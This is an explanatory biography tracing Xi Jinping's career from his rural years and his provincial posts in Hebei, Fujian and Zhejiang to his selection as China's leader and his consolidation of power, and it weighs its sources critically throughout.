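# Xi Jinping's career: from county official to leader of China, and how AI reached his agenda

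## The offices he holds and how he entered the Party's service, 1953–1982

Xi Jinping, born in Beijing on 15 June 1953, is the leader of China. In November 2012 he became General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party (the Party) and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He became President of the People's Republic in March 2013. *Xi Jinping*, a 2022 profile by the American think tank Brookings, lists more than a dozen posts below these three. Most are chairs of Party committees, on subjects ranging from national security and foreign affairs to network security and information technology.

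The presidency carries the least power of the three, although it is the title foreign governments use. A President receives ambassadors, signs laws and makes state visits. The Party makes the decisions and directs the ministries, courts and legislature through its own committees. It also controls the army, through the Central Military Commission. Deng Xiaoping ran China for most of the 1980s without being President or head of the Party. He was only chairman of the Central Military Commission, as the historian Joseph Torigian points out in an interview in ChinaTalk's *Xi Zhongxun's Second Act*. Of the three offices, only the presidency had a two-term limit, which the legislature abolished in 2018.

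Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led China before Xi, also held all three offices. According to a reviewer in the London Review of Books, Xi differs from them in having no clear deputy or obvious rival, whereas Jiang and Hu worked beside powerful premiers.

Formally, the General Secretary is elected. Every five years a Party congress elects a Central Committee of about 200 full members. That committee then chooses the General Secretary and the Politburo Standing Committee, the inner group that makes the main decisions (Li, 2022, *Critical Issues Confronting China Lecture featuring Cheng Li*). Serious contenders have usually spent decades in posts around the country.

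### The ladder

A career like Xi's moves up from county to city to province to the central leadership. In *Xi Jinping's Inner Circle*, Li (2016) observes that since the reforms of the late 1970s top leaders have usually first gained substantial experience running provinces. Li counts 25 years of county, city and provincial posts for Xi.

Each level of government has two leaders. A mayor or governor runs the government, and a Party secretary runs the Party committee, which sets policy and controls appointments. The secretary outranks the governor because the governor sits on that committee as a deputy. Xi's official CV of 2007, published as China Daily's *Xi Jinping*, lists him as deputy secretary of Fujian province's Party committee while he was its governor, from 2000 to 2002, so the province's Party secretary was his superior. When he moved to Zhejiang in 2002, he was first acting governor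 and was promoted to Party secretary soon after.

The Party's Organization Department, its personnel office, manages these moves. Alfred Chan, who published a political biography of Xi in 2022, says in The China Project's *Setting the record straight on Xi Jinping* that the department recruits officials young, then rotates them between regions and levels and monitors them until a few reach the top. He counts Xi among its recruits. The department has branches at every level. *Reshaping the State*, a volume from the Australian National University's press, describes one county's branch, including the basic information form and inspection template it uses for officials. Inspectors interview an official's superiors, colleagues and subordinates and write up their answers. Xi was assessed early in his career. In 1983 Li Rui, a former secretary of Mao Zedong who then worked on selecting young officials,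 sent a man to Hebei specifically to report on him, and the resulting assessment called Xi vigorous, resilient and enterprising.

The assessors are Party officials with patrons and friends, so they are not neutral, and ambitious people cultivate them. According to *Portrait of Vice President Xi Jinping* (2009), a leaked cable from the US Embassy in Beijing, a former friend of Xi's told American diplomats that Xi had thought it important from the start to know people in the Organization Department. The cable rests on this one unnamed man, a political scientist who had lived across the hall from Xi from 1977 to 1982.

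### A purged father and a village in Shaanxi

Xi began life with excellent political connections but later lost them. His father, Xi Zhongxun, was a revolutionary from Shaanxi, in the north-west, who in 1959 became the youngest of China's vice-premiers. Xi Jinping was a "princeling", as children of senior Party leaders are called, and went to school with the children of generals.

This ended in 1962 because of a novel about Liu Zhidan, a dead guerrilla commander who had been Xi Zhongxun's mentor. Liu's sister-in-law was writing it. Xi Zhongxun advised her against it, then gave way when other veterans pressed him. Torigian says in the ChinaTalk interview that Yan Hongyan, a rival from the same region, refused to believe she had written the book, took Xi Zhongxun for the real author and complained. Others in the leadership brought the matter to Mao, who was preoccupied with class struggle and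 condemned the book. Torigian cannot say whether Mao believed the charge or merely found it useful. Xi Zhongxun and people around him then suffered sixteen years of persecution.

Xi Jinping was nine when his father fell from power. After the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, Red Guards detained and humiliated him and forced his mother to join in the denunciations. A half-sister killed herself. Xi said in 1996 that he had gone to jail four times. *What Xi Jinping Learnt from His Father* (Torigian, 2025) quotes the historian Gao Wenqian, who attributes Xi's forbearance and his habit of concealing his intentions to his father's fall. This explanation is plausible but can't be tested.

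In January 1969, aged 15, Xi left Beijing for Liangjiahe, a village of cave dwellings near Yan'an, the old Communist base in Shaanxi. Mao had ordered city youths to the countryside to learn from the peasants. Xi got on badly with the peasants, and after a few months he ran away to Beijing, where police arrested him and made him dig ditches. He then returned to the village and stayed until 1975.

Xi's political career began in that village, where he applied eight times to the Communist Youth League before it admitted him, and ten times to the Party. The obstacle was his father's case. The secretary of the local commune rebuked one of Xi's supporters for trying to admit the "son of a black gang". A new commune secretary forwarded Xi's Party application, and the county committee approved it in January 1974, when Xi was 20 and his father was still in custody. Xi then became secretary of the village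 Party branch, the lowest level of the Party's organization.

Xi asked ten times to join the Party, although it had wrecked his family. The former friend in the embassy's cable thought he did it to survive. The friend said that other young people in their circle made up for lost years with drink, romance and Western novels, while Xi chose to become "redder than the red". This friend and another felt betrayed. Torigian gives more weight to belief in *The Party's Interests Come First*, his 2025 biography of Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun. He writes that Party culture treats suffering at the Party's hands as "forging", a trial that hardens commitment, and that Xi Zhongxun himself saw it that way. When the father was allowed a family visit in 1972, he urged his son to apply. Xi has since said that he went through a period of doubt in the countryside and that his faith is firmer for it.

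There is reason to be cautious about this whole account, because the Party has made the cave years a central part of Xi's public image. The reviewer in the London Review of Books considers the story broadly accurate but "merely the authorised story", and mentions that the biographer Michael Sheridan doubts that Xi spent his evenings reading Marx. The evidence for the applications is stronger.

### Two degrees from Tsinghua

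Party work also got Xi into university. China abolished its university entrance examination in 1966 and restored it in 1977. In between, universities took "worker-peasant-soldier students", young people who had worked for some years. A commune, factory or army unit recommended them for their class background and political conduct, and higher authorities then approved them. Academic preparation counted for little, and Xi's own schooling had stopped at 13.

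Xi applied to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1973, when the authorities were experimenting with a written test, but the university rejected him because of his father. In 1975 his county received two Tsinghua places, and its Party committee, whose officials knew him as a village branch secretary, nominated him for one. Xi listed Tsinghua as his first, second and third choice. The radicals who controlled the university were busy with other matters that summer, and an administrator, Liu Bing, admitted him.

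According to his official CV, Xi studied basic organic synthesis in Tsinghua's department of chemical engineering from 1975 to 1979. *Chinese Politics in the Era of Xi Jinping, by Willy Wo-Lap Lam*, a book review in Times Higher Education, discounts the degree because Tsinghua was then a stronghold of the Cultural Revolution. The embassy's contact went further and called Xi's first degree a three-year course in applied Marxism, obtained through a "worker-peasant-soldier revolutionary committee". The committee looks like a garbled memory of the "worker-peasant-soldier" student category, and the diplomats' own note in the same cable gives his dates at Tsinghua as 1975 to 1979. There is no serious doubt that he studied there, but it is harder to know how much chemistry he learned, given how he was admitted and how much of the timetable was politics.

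His second Tsinghua degree, a doctorate in law, has drawn more suspicion. Xi took it part-time between 1998 and 2002, while he was deputy Party secretary of Fujian and, from 1999, its acting governor and then governor. His thesis is about bringing farm produce to market. The blog dimsums (2012), whose author spent several hours with the 200-odd pages, translates the title as "Tentative Study of Agricultural Marketization" and finds the contents remarkably close to the farm policy that China later adopted. It also leaves open who wrote the thesis.

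In August 2013 the *Sunday Times* obtained a copy of the thesis and reported the doubts of some Chinese academics. ScienceGuide's *Plagiarism at the top?* (2013) summarised them: Xi had written the thesis "with the help of others", its topic was far from law, and people who helped had won promotion soon afterwards. The point about law is weak, because Chinese universities award doctorates "of law" across a broad family of subjects. The CV gives Xi's as Marxist theory and ideological education, though the thesis's topic, farm marketing, is an odd fit for that too. The point about help is more serious, because a sitting governor had little time for research and plenty of staff. But the promotions are circumstantial evidence and do not show who wrote which page.

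Chan told The China Project that the dissertation is "readily available", which rules out the idea that Xi has hidden it but does not settle who wrote it. In 2019 the news agency AFP checked a dozen officials' theses with plagiarism software and found copying by six of them, including a member of the Politburo, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. Such degrees were certainly in demand, and experts cited in the same AFP report, in The Hans India (2019), link degrees closely to promotion in the Party. That gives officials a motive for cutting corners, but it is not evidence against Xi in particular.

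### Secretary to Geng Biao

By the time Xi graduated, in April 1979, his father was back in favour and running Guangdong province. Xi went straight to work as one of three *mishu*, or personal secretaries, to Geng Biao, a vice-premier and Politburo member who was also secretary general of the Central Military Commission. Geng became defence minister in March 1981.

Xi got the job through his family. His father and Geng had known each other since 1936, and his mother recommended him. The reviewer in the London Review of Books sees "little doubt" that his father helped. The embassy's contact had the impression that the two men traded favors, with Xi Zhongxun finding Geng's daughter a position in Guangdong, but the contact is the only source for the trade.

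A *mishu* drafts papers, controls access to his boss and remembers the details of his boss's work. Xi memorised hundreds of telephone numbers. He sat in on central meetings, handled confidential documents, joined inspections of the armed forces and worked on Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. In May 1980 he accompanied Geng to the United States, where the delegation visited the Pentagon and the White House. Few people of 26 saw as much of how the top of the system worked. The post also made him an officer on active service, so he had a military record when he later joined the Central Military Commission, unlike Jiang and Hu.

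He gave it up in March 1982 to become deputy Party secretary of Zhengding, a poor county in Hebei. *Elite and Deft, Xi Aimed High Early in China* (Johnson, 2012) calls this an "odd request", because millions of young people were still struggling to get back to the cities from the countryside.

Xi has described his decision to leave Geng's office as idealism. He said that others of his background wanted to enjoy themselves after the lost decade, while he wanted to return to the grass roots and help prevent another Cultural Revolution, and that it saddened him that his friends did not understand. The friend across the hall remembered Xi reasoning that staying with Geng would shrink his power base until it rested only on his father's and Geng's networks. Xi told him that the provinces were his "only path to central power" and that he "would be back one day". According to Geng's official biography,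 Geng had begun to cut the number of his secretaries, and Xi took the hint and resigned.

The dates are consistent with Xi leaving because his patron was losing power. Geng ceased to be vice-premier in May 1982, two months after Xi left, and lost the defence ministry later that year, according to MDWiki's *Geng Biao*. Xi read Geng's papers every day and may well have seen this coming. Geng's decline could explain why Xi left him, but not why he went to Zhengding. Xi's father was, as Shi Jiangtao writes, "at the height of his powers" and could surely have found him another post in Beijing.

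Torigian, asked about Xi's motives more generally, rejects the choice between conviction and calculation as a "false binary", and Xi's choice of a county supports that view. He first wanted to go to Pingshan, a Hebei county where the Party had one of its last headquarters before it took Beijing in 1949, but dropped the idea when he heard that factional feeling there was "explosive". This suggests that he cared about both the Party's revolutionary history and his own career.

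Two other rising officials volunteered for rural duty at the same time as Xi, including Liu Yuan, son of the former head of state Liu Shaoqi, as the New York Times recounted in its series *Changing of the Guard* (2012). Their timing was good, because between 1982 and 1984 the reform leadership used the Party's personnel system to replace Mao-era officials permanently, from the centre down to the townships (Chen et al., 2023). This opened posts across the countryside, and Xi, at 28, had a degree, eight years of Party membership and a father in the leadership.

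## Provincial posts in Hebei, Fujian, Zhejiang and Shanghai, 1982–2007

### Zhengding, 1982–1985

In Zhengding, Xi was one of two deputy Party secretaries. Average income in the county was 148 yuan in 1981. Zhengding grew plenty of grain, but it was poor partly because it had to sell a large quota to the state at low prices. Xi and the other deputy, Lü Yulan, wrote to the central authorities about the burden, and they cut the county's annual quota by 14 million kilograms.

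Xi also pushed household farming contracts. Peasants worked the land collectively under the commune system, while a contract gave one household a plot and let it keep whatever it grew beyond a fixed amount it had to deliver. Xi tried the contracts in one of the poorer communes, although some county leaders had reservations. In 1983 Zhengding became the first county in Hebei to adopt contracts of five years or longer. Reported income passed 400 yuan in 1984.

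That is a near tripling in three years, but rural income per head also rose across China over the same period, from about 223 yuan to 355, as household contracts spread and the state paid more for crops. If the county's figures are right, Zhengding went from well below the national rural average to somewhat above it. Xi didn't invent the policy either, since villages in Anhui province had been dividing up their land since 1978.

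In July 1983, aged 30, Xi became Party secretary of Zhengding county. He brought in younger officials and tried to attract tourists. When state television was preparing to film the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, he persuaded the producers to work in Zhengding and found 3.5 million yuan to build the family mansion as a permanent attraction. Half a million tourists came in 1985.

The central leadership then wanted Xi on the standing committee of Hebei's provincial Party committee. Gao Yang, the provincial Party secretary, thought him too young and opposed the appointment. The Organization Department bypassed Gao by moving Xi to another province, a transfer it decided on while Xi was in Iowa on a study tour of corn processing.

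### Fujian, 1985–2002

Xi spent the next seventeen years in Fujian, a coastal province facing Taiwan. In June 1985 he became a vice mayor of Xiamen, one of the four original special economic zones, where foreign investors paid lower taxes and faced looser rules. He had limited authority and arrived at a bad time, because the central government was cooling an overheated economy and Fujian's reformist Party secretary, Xiang Nan, soon had to resign. Xi's main project was a development strategy for 1985–2000, for which about a thousand scholars and officials studied 21 topics, including whether Xiamen could become a free port.

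He left in June 1988 to become Party secretary of Ningde, a poor and mountainous prefecture. Xinhua's *Exploring Xi's economic thought from local governance perspective* (2023), an official account, describes his visit in July 1989 to Xiadang, a township without a road, tap water or electric light. The trip took him five hours by car and four and a half on foot. Pan Xincheng, a former vice-governor, recalls that local officials expected Xi to go to Beijing and come back with money and projects. His recollection is in Xiamen University's *机关党支部理论学习参考* (2020), a collection of official interviews with Xi's old colleagues, all of them admiring. It is more credible than most because he concedes that people saw Xi first as his father's son.

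Xi told people in Ningde not to expect miracles and instead had its officials investigated, some of whom had been building expensive houses with public money. Between January and September 1989, investigators looked into 2,000 officials and prosecuted 441. They confiscated four houses and demolished five. Fines totaled about 700,000 yuan, or roughly 350 yuan per official investigated, so most of the cases must have been small.

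In May 1990 Xi became Party secretary of Fuzhou, the provincial capital. He had a plan drawn up with targets for three, eight and twenty years ahead, promoted a new airport, and moved nearly 10,000 people out of one slum. He drew criticism when the Hong Kong developer Li Ka-shing demolished historic buildings in the old city to build luxury homes.

Fuzhou's economy certainly boomed under Xi, but how fast it grew is uncertain. Some English-language accounts put the city's output above 100 billion yuan in 1990 and above 400 billion in 1995, which is roughly ten times too much. The Fujian provincial government (2025) gives 46.4 billion for 1995. The error probably comes from translation, because Chinese speakers count large sums in *yi*, units of 100 million, so 400 *yi* is 40 billion. The reported growth rates also conflict. One is more than 20 per cent in every year from 1990 to 1995, and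 another is an average of 12.6 per cent from 1990 to 1998. If both were true, growth would have collapsed to about 1 per cent a year after 1995.

From October 1995 he was a deputy secretary of the provincial Party committee, in charge of rural affairs. He oversaw the resettlement of 16,706 people from fishing boats onto land. In August 1999 he became acting governor, and the provincial legislature elected him governor in 2000. By then Fujian had risen to 11th among China's provinces by total output, from 22nd in 1978, according to his former aide Pan Zheng in Xiamen University's collection. Xi helped with that rise in three of the province's cities and prefectures, but most of it cannot be credited to his governorship. He left for Zhejiang, the next province up the coast, in October 2002.

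### Zhejiang and Shanghai, 2002–2007

Xi became Zhejiang's Party secretary in November 2002, after a few weeks as acting governor. It was his first time as the most powerful official in a province. His programme, the "Double Eight Strategy" of 2003, listed eight advantages Zhejiang had and eight ways to use them. Much of it concerned upgrading industry, linking the province with Shanghai and cleaning up pollution. Businesses and citizens had needed official approval for 3,251 matters, and Xi cut that number to 856 by 2006.

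Zhejiang's strength was private business, which Xi called the province's "precious treasure". He visited the carmaker Geely and gave it state support, and he backed Alibaba, the internet company Jack Ma had founded in Hangzhou, the provincial capital. Both firms existed before he came. The number of large private companies in the province rose modestly while he was there, from 183 to 203.

Zhejiang's economy grew by an average of about 14 per cent a year under Xi, by the province's figures. This was well above its targets. China Daily's *Major Targets for 2003* (2003) gives a growth target of "over 10 percent" for that year, and China Daily's *Building up a comprehensively well-to-do society* (2003) gives a goal of 1,000 billion yuan of output by 2007, which the province passed three years early, in 2004. China as a whole grew by between 10 and 14 per cent a year in this period, so Zhejiang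 did slightly better than the country.

In September 2006 the central leadership dismissed Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Liangyu, over the misuse of the city's social security fund. An acting secretary filled in until 24 March 2007, when Xi took over. Many local officials feared they would be next, and Xi promised there would be no purge. He toured the city, spoke about jobs, housing and health care, and followed the central line. He also turned down an 800-square-metre mansion and a special train, which Party rules reserved for national leaders. He left for the central leadership in Beijing in October, after seven months, which was too short a time to build an economic record.

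### Digital Fujian and Digital Zhejiang

Xi's first technology programme, "Digital Fujian", began as a project proposal that Wang Qinmin, a vice-president of Fuzhou University, sent him in the autumn of 2000, when Xi was governor. On 12 October Xi wrote a full page of instructions on it. He wrote that the provincial government should give the project its full support because it was one of the most important "commanding heights" of technology in the world, and he suggested a leading group to run it, with himself as head. Fujian Daily (2023) quotes these instructions and reports what followed. On 27 October the provincial Party committee included Digital Fujian in its proposals for the next five-year plan, and on 23 December Xi chaired the meeting that settled its definition and goals. An advisory group of experts followed in March 2001.

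Government offices at the time kept their own records, often on paper and in forms that other offices could not use. The committee's resolution called for digitizing these records, connecting the offices by network and sharing the data. Wang remembers Xi saying he wanted to click a mouse and see the whole province's data. In May 2001 the provincial newspaper went further, promising readers conveniences such as a microwave oven and a washing machine that they could start from a handheld computer on the way home.

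Construction was slower. In 2001 Fujian began work on a common government network, with shared systems for exchanging data and keeping it secure. The network covered the province only at the end of 2009, seven years after Xi had left, according to Song Zhigang of a Fujian digital research institute, in an interview published by Huanqiu. How much the province spent is unclear. An anecdote in Xiamen University's collection, told as praise, illustrates how poorly connected some of Fujian was. In April 2002 Xi chatted with farmers in a village on the border with Jiangxi province, and none of them recognised him. They had no cable television, and their dishes picked up only Jiangxi's channels, which showed Jiangxi's governor on the news. To telephone elsewhere in Fujian, they had to go to a post office across the border. Xi ordered that both the television and telephone problems be fixed.

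He repeated the idea in Zhejiang in 2003, and in this case a news report from the time survives. *"Digital Zhejiang" well underway* (Han, 2003) quotes Chen Daxin, director of the province's information industry department. Chen said Zhejiang had set aside 3.5 billion yuan to put government services online and planned to finish the main framework by 2007. He also said the province's information industry had been booming for several years and that Nokia and Toshiba had invested there. Han does not mention Xi, but this proves little, since a department head would naturally talk about the department's work. The report confirms the programme and some of its funding but does not show whose idea it was.

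Later accounts give larger sums. *“数字福建”照见“数字中国”* (Wang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), written for Xinhua, mentions a "ten-billion-yuan" project for informatization, the official word for the spread of computers and networks through government and the economy. (Some English accounts mistakenly say a hundred billion, the same error as with Fuzhou.) *Digital initiative turns city into innovation hub* (Xu and Chen, 2025) puts total investment in information infrastructure at 62.5 billion yuan, without saying over which years. The three figures probably count different things, from the government's own systems up to the whole province's networks. Research was a weaker point. A provincial plan on the website of the Ministry of Science and Technology, *浙江省区域创新体系建设方案*, aimed to bring research and development to just 1 per cent of output by 2007.

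As General Secretary, Xi has presented these programmes as part of his own record. On 18 October 2021 he spoke on the digital economy at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group. At these sessions an expert usually lectures and Xi then gives instructions. According to the official English text, *Expand and Strengthen the Digital Economy* (Xi, 2023), he said, "I have always attached importance to digital technology". He added that he had proposed Digital Fujian in 2000 and planned Digital Zhejiang in 2003, then listed his statements on the subject since 2012. Given Wang's document, "proposed" overstates his role. In a 2018 letter Xi had claimed only to have made the decision to build Digital Fujian, which the documents support.

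State media and officials go further than Xi did in the speech. Zhang, Chen and Lan (2024), writing in an economics journal at Xiamen University, call Digital Fujian the "ideological source and practical starting point" of Digital China, the national programme. Fujian Daily and Song used the same phrase, and Xinhua used a close variant. A phrase shared by a newspaper, a research institute and a university journal is a Party formula, and its repetition adds no evidence. In its *福建省数字政府改革和建设总体方案* (2022), the Fujian provincial government likewise traces its online services to Xi's decision of 2000. More than 80 per cent of them could by then be completed entirely online, but that owes at least as much to developments over the twenty years in between. Xu and Chen also give Xi credit for Hangzhou's present technology companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek. Better networks must have helped,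 but Alibaba started there in 1999, before Xi arrived in Zhejiang.

The dates suggest that Xi's digital work in Fujian followed national policy rather than starting it. The Central Committee met in Beijing from 9 to 11 October 2000, ending the day before Xi wrote his instructions, and made informatization a theme of the national five-year plan. Its text referred to using a latecomer's advantages to achieve leapfrog development of the productive forces, and Xi used almost the same words about Digital Fujian that December. In August 2002, before Digital Zhejiang existed, the central government sent every province instructions on online government (translated in DigiChina's *National Informatization Leading Group Guiding Opinions concerning Our Country’s E-Government Construction* (2002)). A national strategy for 2006–2020 followed in March 2006, while Xi was still in Hangzhou (DigiChina's *2006-2020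 National Informatization Development Strategy* (2006)). Xi carried out central policy early and willingly, quicker than many governors, and he remembered it when he led the country. He does seem to have kept the "Digital" label, calling for a "Digital China" at an internet conference in 2015.

### Did results earn promotion?

According to Fujian Daily, some Fujian officials misunderstood the name of Xi's Digital Fujian programme. *Shuzi* means both "digital" and "figures", and they thought the programme was another case of "figures make officials", an old phrase used to complain that cadres win promotion with flattering statistics. Economists and political scientists have tested whether better figures actually lead to promotion.

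In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), the economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied the Party secretaries and governors of 28 provinces from 1979 to 1995. They compared each province's economic growth with whether its leaders were promoted, stayed at the same level or left office. Faster growth made promotion more likely and removal less likely. Average growth over a leader's whole term had a stronger effect than growth in the latest year, as one would expect if superiors were trying to judge ability and discount luck. The result became the main evidence for the view that China grew fast because its officials were competing for promotion.

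Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) disagreed in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They used biographies of Central Committee members and the Party's published membership lists to estimate what raised a member's standing at each congress since the reforms began. The Party lists full members in order of the strokes in their surnames, but it lists alternates, who cannot vote, in order of the votes they received. Since only the alternates' order shows their rank, the researchers used a statistical method for partly visible rankings. They found no evidence that growth raised a member's standing, but ties to top leaders, education and the amount of revenue a province collected did.

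One study measures job changes among provincial chiefs and the other measures rank within the Party elite, so both could be right. In *Political Selection in China*, Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) offered a way to combine the two findings. They counted a provincial leader as connected if he had once worked alongside someone now at the top, and found that good growth helped a leader's chances mainly when he had such a connection. They explain this by arguing that top leaders want able subordinates but fear able rivals, which makes a former colleague a safer choice. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found in *Does Performance Matter?* that economic results weigh more in promotions at lower levels of government than at the provincial level. All of these studies share two weaknesses. The growth figures come from governments whose leaders gain from them, and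 well-connected officials may get the provinces that were going to grow anyway.

In September 1997 the Party congress elected 151 alternates to the Central Committee, and Xi came last, a result of the kind that Shih and colleagues used. He had just spent six years running a booming provincial capital. The usual explanation is that delegates disliked the children of leaders. This is plausible, but the ballot was secret. If it is right, Xi's family name lost him votes among the delegates while helping him with the people who chose the candidates.

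*Who Does Xi Jinping Know and How Does He Know Them?*, by Alice Miller, a China analyst at the Hoover Institution, traces Xi's ties to his superiors. Jia Qinglin was Fujian's Party secretary from 1993 to 1996 and joined the Politburo in 1997. When a huge smuggling scandal broke in Xiamen in 1999, Miller judges that Xi probably helped to keep it from tainting Jia and his wife. He Guoqiang was governor of Fujian just before Xi and headed the Party's Organization Department from 2002 to 2007. Miller thinks it likely that he eased Xi's promotion in Zhejiang. She infers this from overlapping posts, the kind of tie that Ruixue Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim counted, but she warns that having worked together does not make two officials allies.

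The order of events is also evidence against growth as the main cause of Xi's rise. Hebei's Party secretary blocked him after the county's best years, and the centre promoted him anyway. He became a full member of the Central Committee in November 2002, within weeks of reaching Zhejiang, so the province's growth of 14 per cent a year could have helped him only in 2007.

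## How he was chosen in 2007, took office in 2012–13 and has kept power

### The selection of 2007

When Xi became Shanghai's party secretary in March 2007, he was a member of the Central Committee but had never sat on the Politburo. By the end of October he was China's likely next leader. Most of the bargaining behind this was private, but parts of the procedure are known.

On 25 June about 400 Central Committee members and other senior officials gathered in Beijing to recommend names for the next Politburo. Each received an orange ballot listing nearly 200 ministerial-rank officials and generals. It was the Party's first such poll, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Xi Jinping revived old methods by abandoning intraparty democracy*. The state news agency Xinhua praised the poll as a breakthrough for democracy within the Party but did not report who received the most votes.

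The only account of Xi's result in the poll is second-hand. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007) reproduces a US Embassy cable of 14 November 2007, which reports that an unnamed contact told American diplomats Xi had done very well. A different contact said the poll was meant to find viable candidates, whom the leaders could then check for flaws in their record, health or integrity. If that is right, the poll helped determine who was eligible, and the leaders decided the ranking.

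The Party chose its Central Committee through a separate process. Inspection teams had begun visiting ministries, provinces and state companies the year before, and the leadership sent 33,500 questionnaires to Party members. A working group under the outgoing Politburo then drew up a list of nominees. The congress's 237-member presidium endorsed the list on 17 October, and more than 2,200 delegates began studying it the next day, as China Daily's *Committee candidates considered* (2007) reported. The delegates elected 204 full members, according to the political scientist Yongnian Zheng.

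On 22 October this new committee elected a Politburo of 25 and a Standing Committee of nine. It had no real choice, because at these congresses both bodies had only as many candidates as seats, according to South China Morning Post's *China's backroom power brokers block reform candidates*. Liu's *The New Faces after the 17th Party Congress* lists the Standing Committee's four new members as Xi, Li Keqiang, He Guoqiang and Zhou Yongkang.

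Xi ranked sixth and Li seventh. Li was Party secretary of Liaoning province and a protégé of Hu Jintao from the Communist Youth League. Under an unwritten rule, leaders aged 68 or older at a congress retired. Hu and six others on the committee would be at least 68 by 2012. Xi was 54 and Li 52, so only they could stay, and the higher-ranked of the two could expect to become General Secretary and the other premier. Some analysts in Washington thought the contest was still open. But Xi also took charge of the Secretariat, which handles the Party's daily business, and of the Central Party School, which trains its senior officials. Hu had held both jobs before he became leader.

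### Why Xi and not Li Keqiang

Most of the inside story comes from the embassy's cable. One contact said that Hu first proposed Li as his successor, but a group of retired leaders, including Jiang Zemin, objected that Li lacked experience. Hu then suggested either Xi or the commerce minister, Bo Xilai. The contact said the choice was "obvious" because Bo had made so many enemies. Another contact said the bargain began in March, when Hu wanted to send someone else to Shanghai but gave way to Jiang and Zeng Qinghong, the vice-president and Jiang's long-time aide, who both wanted Xi.

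These accounts are consistent if Hu put Xi forward because he already knew that Jiang and Zeng would accept him. Xi's appointment to Shanghai, three months before the straw poll, is at least publicly known. Two contacts also claimed that Zeng agreed to retire as part of the deal. Zeng did leave the Standing Committee that October, but at 68 he was due to retire anyway.

Several contacts pointed to Xi's father, who had helped Deng Xiaoping's reforms and was respected in the army. Some retired leaders reportedly felt that only their own children could be trusted with the Party. But family can't be the whole explanation. Bo lost even though his father, Bo Yibo, had been one of the most powerful Party elders, and Xi came last among the alternates in 1997 despite his own father's standing.

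Xi's provincial record also helped him, mainly because it was long and free of scandal. The embassy's contacts credited him with experience at every level from the county up and saw no comparable achievement in Li's time in Henan and Liaoning. Li had also governed Henan while the province was hiding an HIV epidemic spread by commercial blood collection.

The claim that Xi had few enemies is the hardest to check. Contacts described him as humble and "not arrogant", and one said that nearly everyone liked him. But they said so after the result was public, when people had reason to speak well of the winner. The cable is good evidence of what well-connected people in Beijing believed that autumn, but much weaker evidence of what Hu and Jiang said to each other. Most likely, Jiang's side wanted someone other than Li, and Xi's family and manner made him acceptable to them without alienating Hu.

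The Party has since disowned this kind of poll. It held a second one in May 2012, in which about 370 full and alternate members of the Central Committee also gave preferences for the Standing Committee, according to South China Morning Post's *Party polls 370 members on choice of top leaders*. Xi dropped the method in 2017 on the ground that it could elect the wrong people. The Party said that some members had voted carelessly or for friends, and it accused three fallen leaders, Zhou Yongkang, Ling Jihua and Sun Zhengcai, of canvassing or buying support. Xi instead consulted 57 serving and retired leaders, while colleagues interviewed 258 senior officials and generals and the military leadership consulted another 32 officers. The criticism covers the 2007 poll, from which Xi reportedly benefited, although the Party has never suggested that he did anything improper. Interviews also suit a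 sitting leader better than ballots because they produce no vote count.

### Apprenticeship and handover, 2007–2013

For the next five years Xi worked under Hu. He ran the Central Party School, supervised the final preparations for the Beijing Olympics of August 2008 and oversaw policy on Hong Kong and Macau. In March 2008 he became vice-president, a post that involved trips abroad and meetings with foreign leaders.

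The most important post was vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Apart from the chairman and his expected successor, the commission's members were generals. Many observers expected Xi to join in September 2009, and they wondered whether the succession was in trouble when a plenum ended without his appointment. He got the post in October 2010. Hu had received it in 1999, three years before becoming General Secretary.

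Bo Xilai caused the most serious disruption. After 2007 he became Party secretary of the city of Chongqing, where he organised mass singing of revolutionary songs and a harsh campaign against organised crime. He also openly sought a seat on the Standing Committee. In February 2012 his former police chief, Wang Lijun, fled to the US consulate in Chengdu and told diplomats that Bo's wife had murdered Neil Heywood, a British businessman. The leadership dismissed Bo from Chongqing in March and expelled him from the Party in September. A court convicted his wife of the murder in August 2012, and in 2013 Bo received a life sentence for corruption and abuse of power.

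Bo was the other name Hu had supposedly offered in 2007, and Bo's fall removed the most popular politician of Xi's generation just before the handover. The case also gave Xi an argument for tighter discipline, and it still has consequences. Carnegie Endowment's *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 investigators opened a case against Huang Qifan, who had been mayor of Chongqing under Bo and had retired eight years earlier.

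On 15 November 2012 the new Central Committee elected Xi General Secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission. On 14 March 2013 the legislature elected him President by 2,952 votes to one, with three abstentions.

Xi took control of the army at once because Hu gave up all his Party posts at the same time. Yang (2026) points out in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* that Jiang had kept the military chairmanship for two years after handing the Party to Hu in 2002, which limited Hu's authority. Generals who owed their careers to Jiang continued to report to him. When Xi took over, retired leaders still had many friends in the system, but none of them commanded troops.

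### Changing the rules, 2012–2023

Xi began with a campaign against corruption. The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection can detain and question members before any court is involved, then recommend expulsion and pass the case to prosecutors. Under Xi it pursued people whom earlier leaders had left alone. Zhou Yongkang, who had joined the Standing Committee alongside Xi in 2007 and controlled the police, received a life sentence in 2015. The campaign also reached Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, two generals who had been vice-chairmen of the military commission under Hu.

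Corruption in the Party was widespread, so investigators rarely had to invent a case. For the same reason, a conviction does not explain why they pursued one official rather than another. The anti-corruption campaign punished bribery and also broke up the networks of people who might have resisted Xi.

In October 2016 a plenum named Xi the "core" of the Central Committee. Deng had used the word for Mao, himself and Jiang, but Hu never received it. The Party requires members to uphold the core, so in practice the title makes open disagreement with Xi a breach of discipline, although it creates no new office. The same plenum adopted new rules on political conduct and internal supervision.

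A year later the Party congress added "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" to the Party constitution. Mao and Deng were the only other leaders named there, and Deng's name was added after his death. The congress also broke the pattern of 2007 by putting nobody on the Standing Committee who was young enough to take over in 2022 and serve two terms. Sun Zhengcai, one of the two men most often mentioned as a successor, had lost his post that July.

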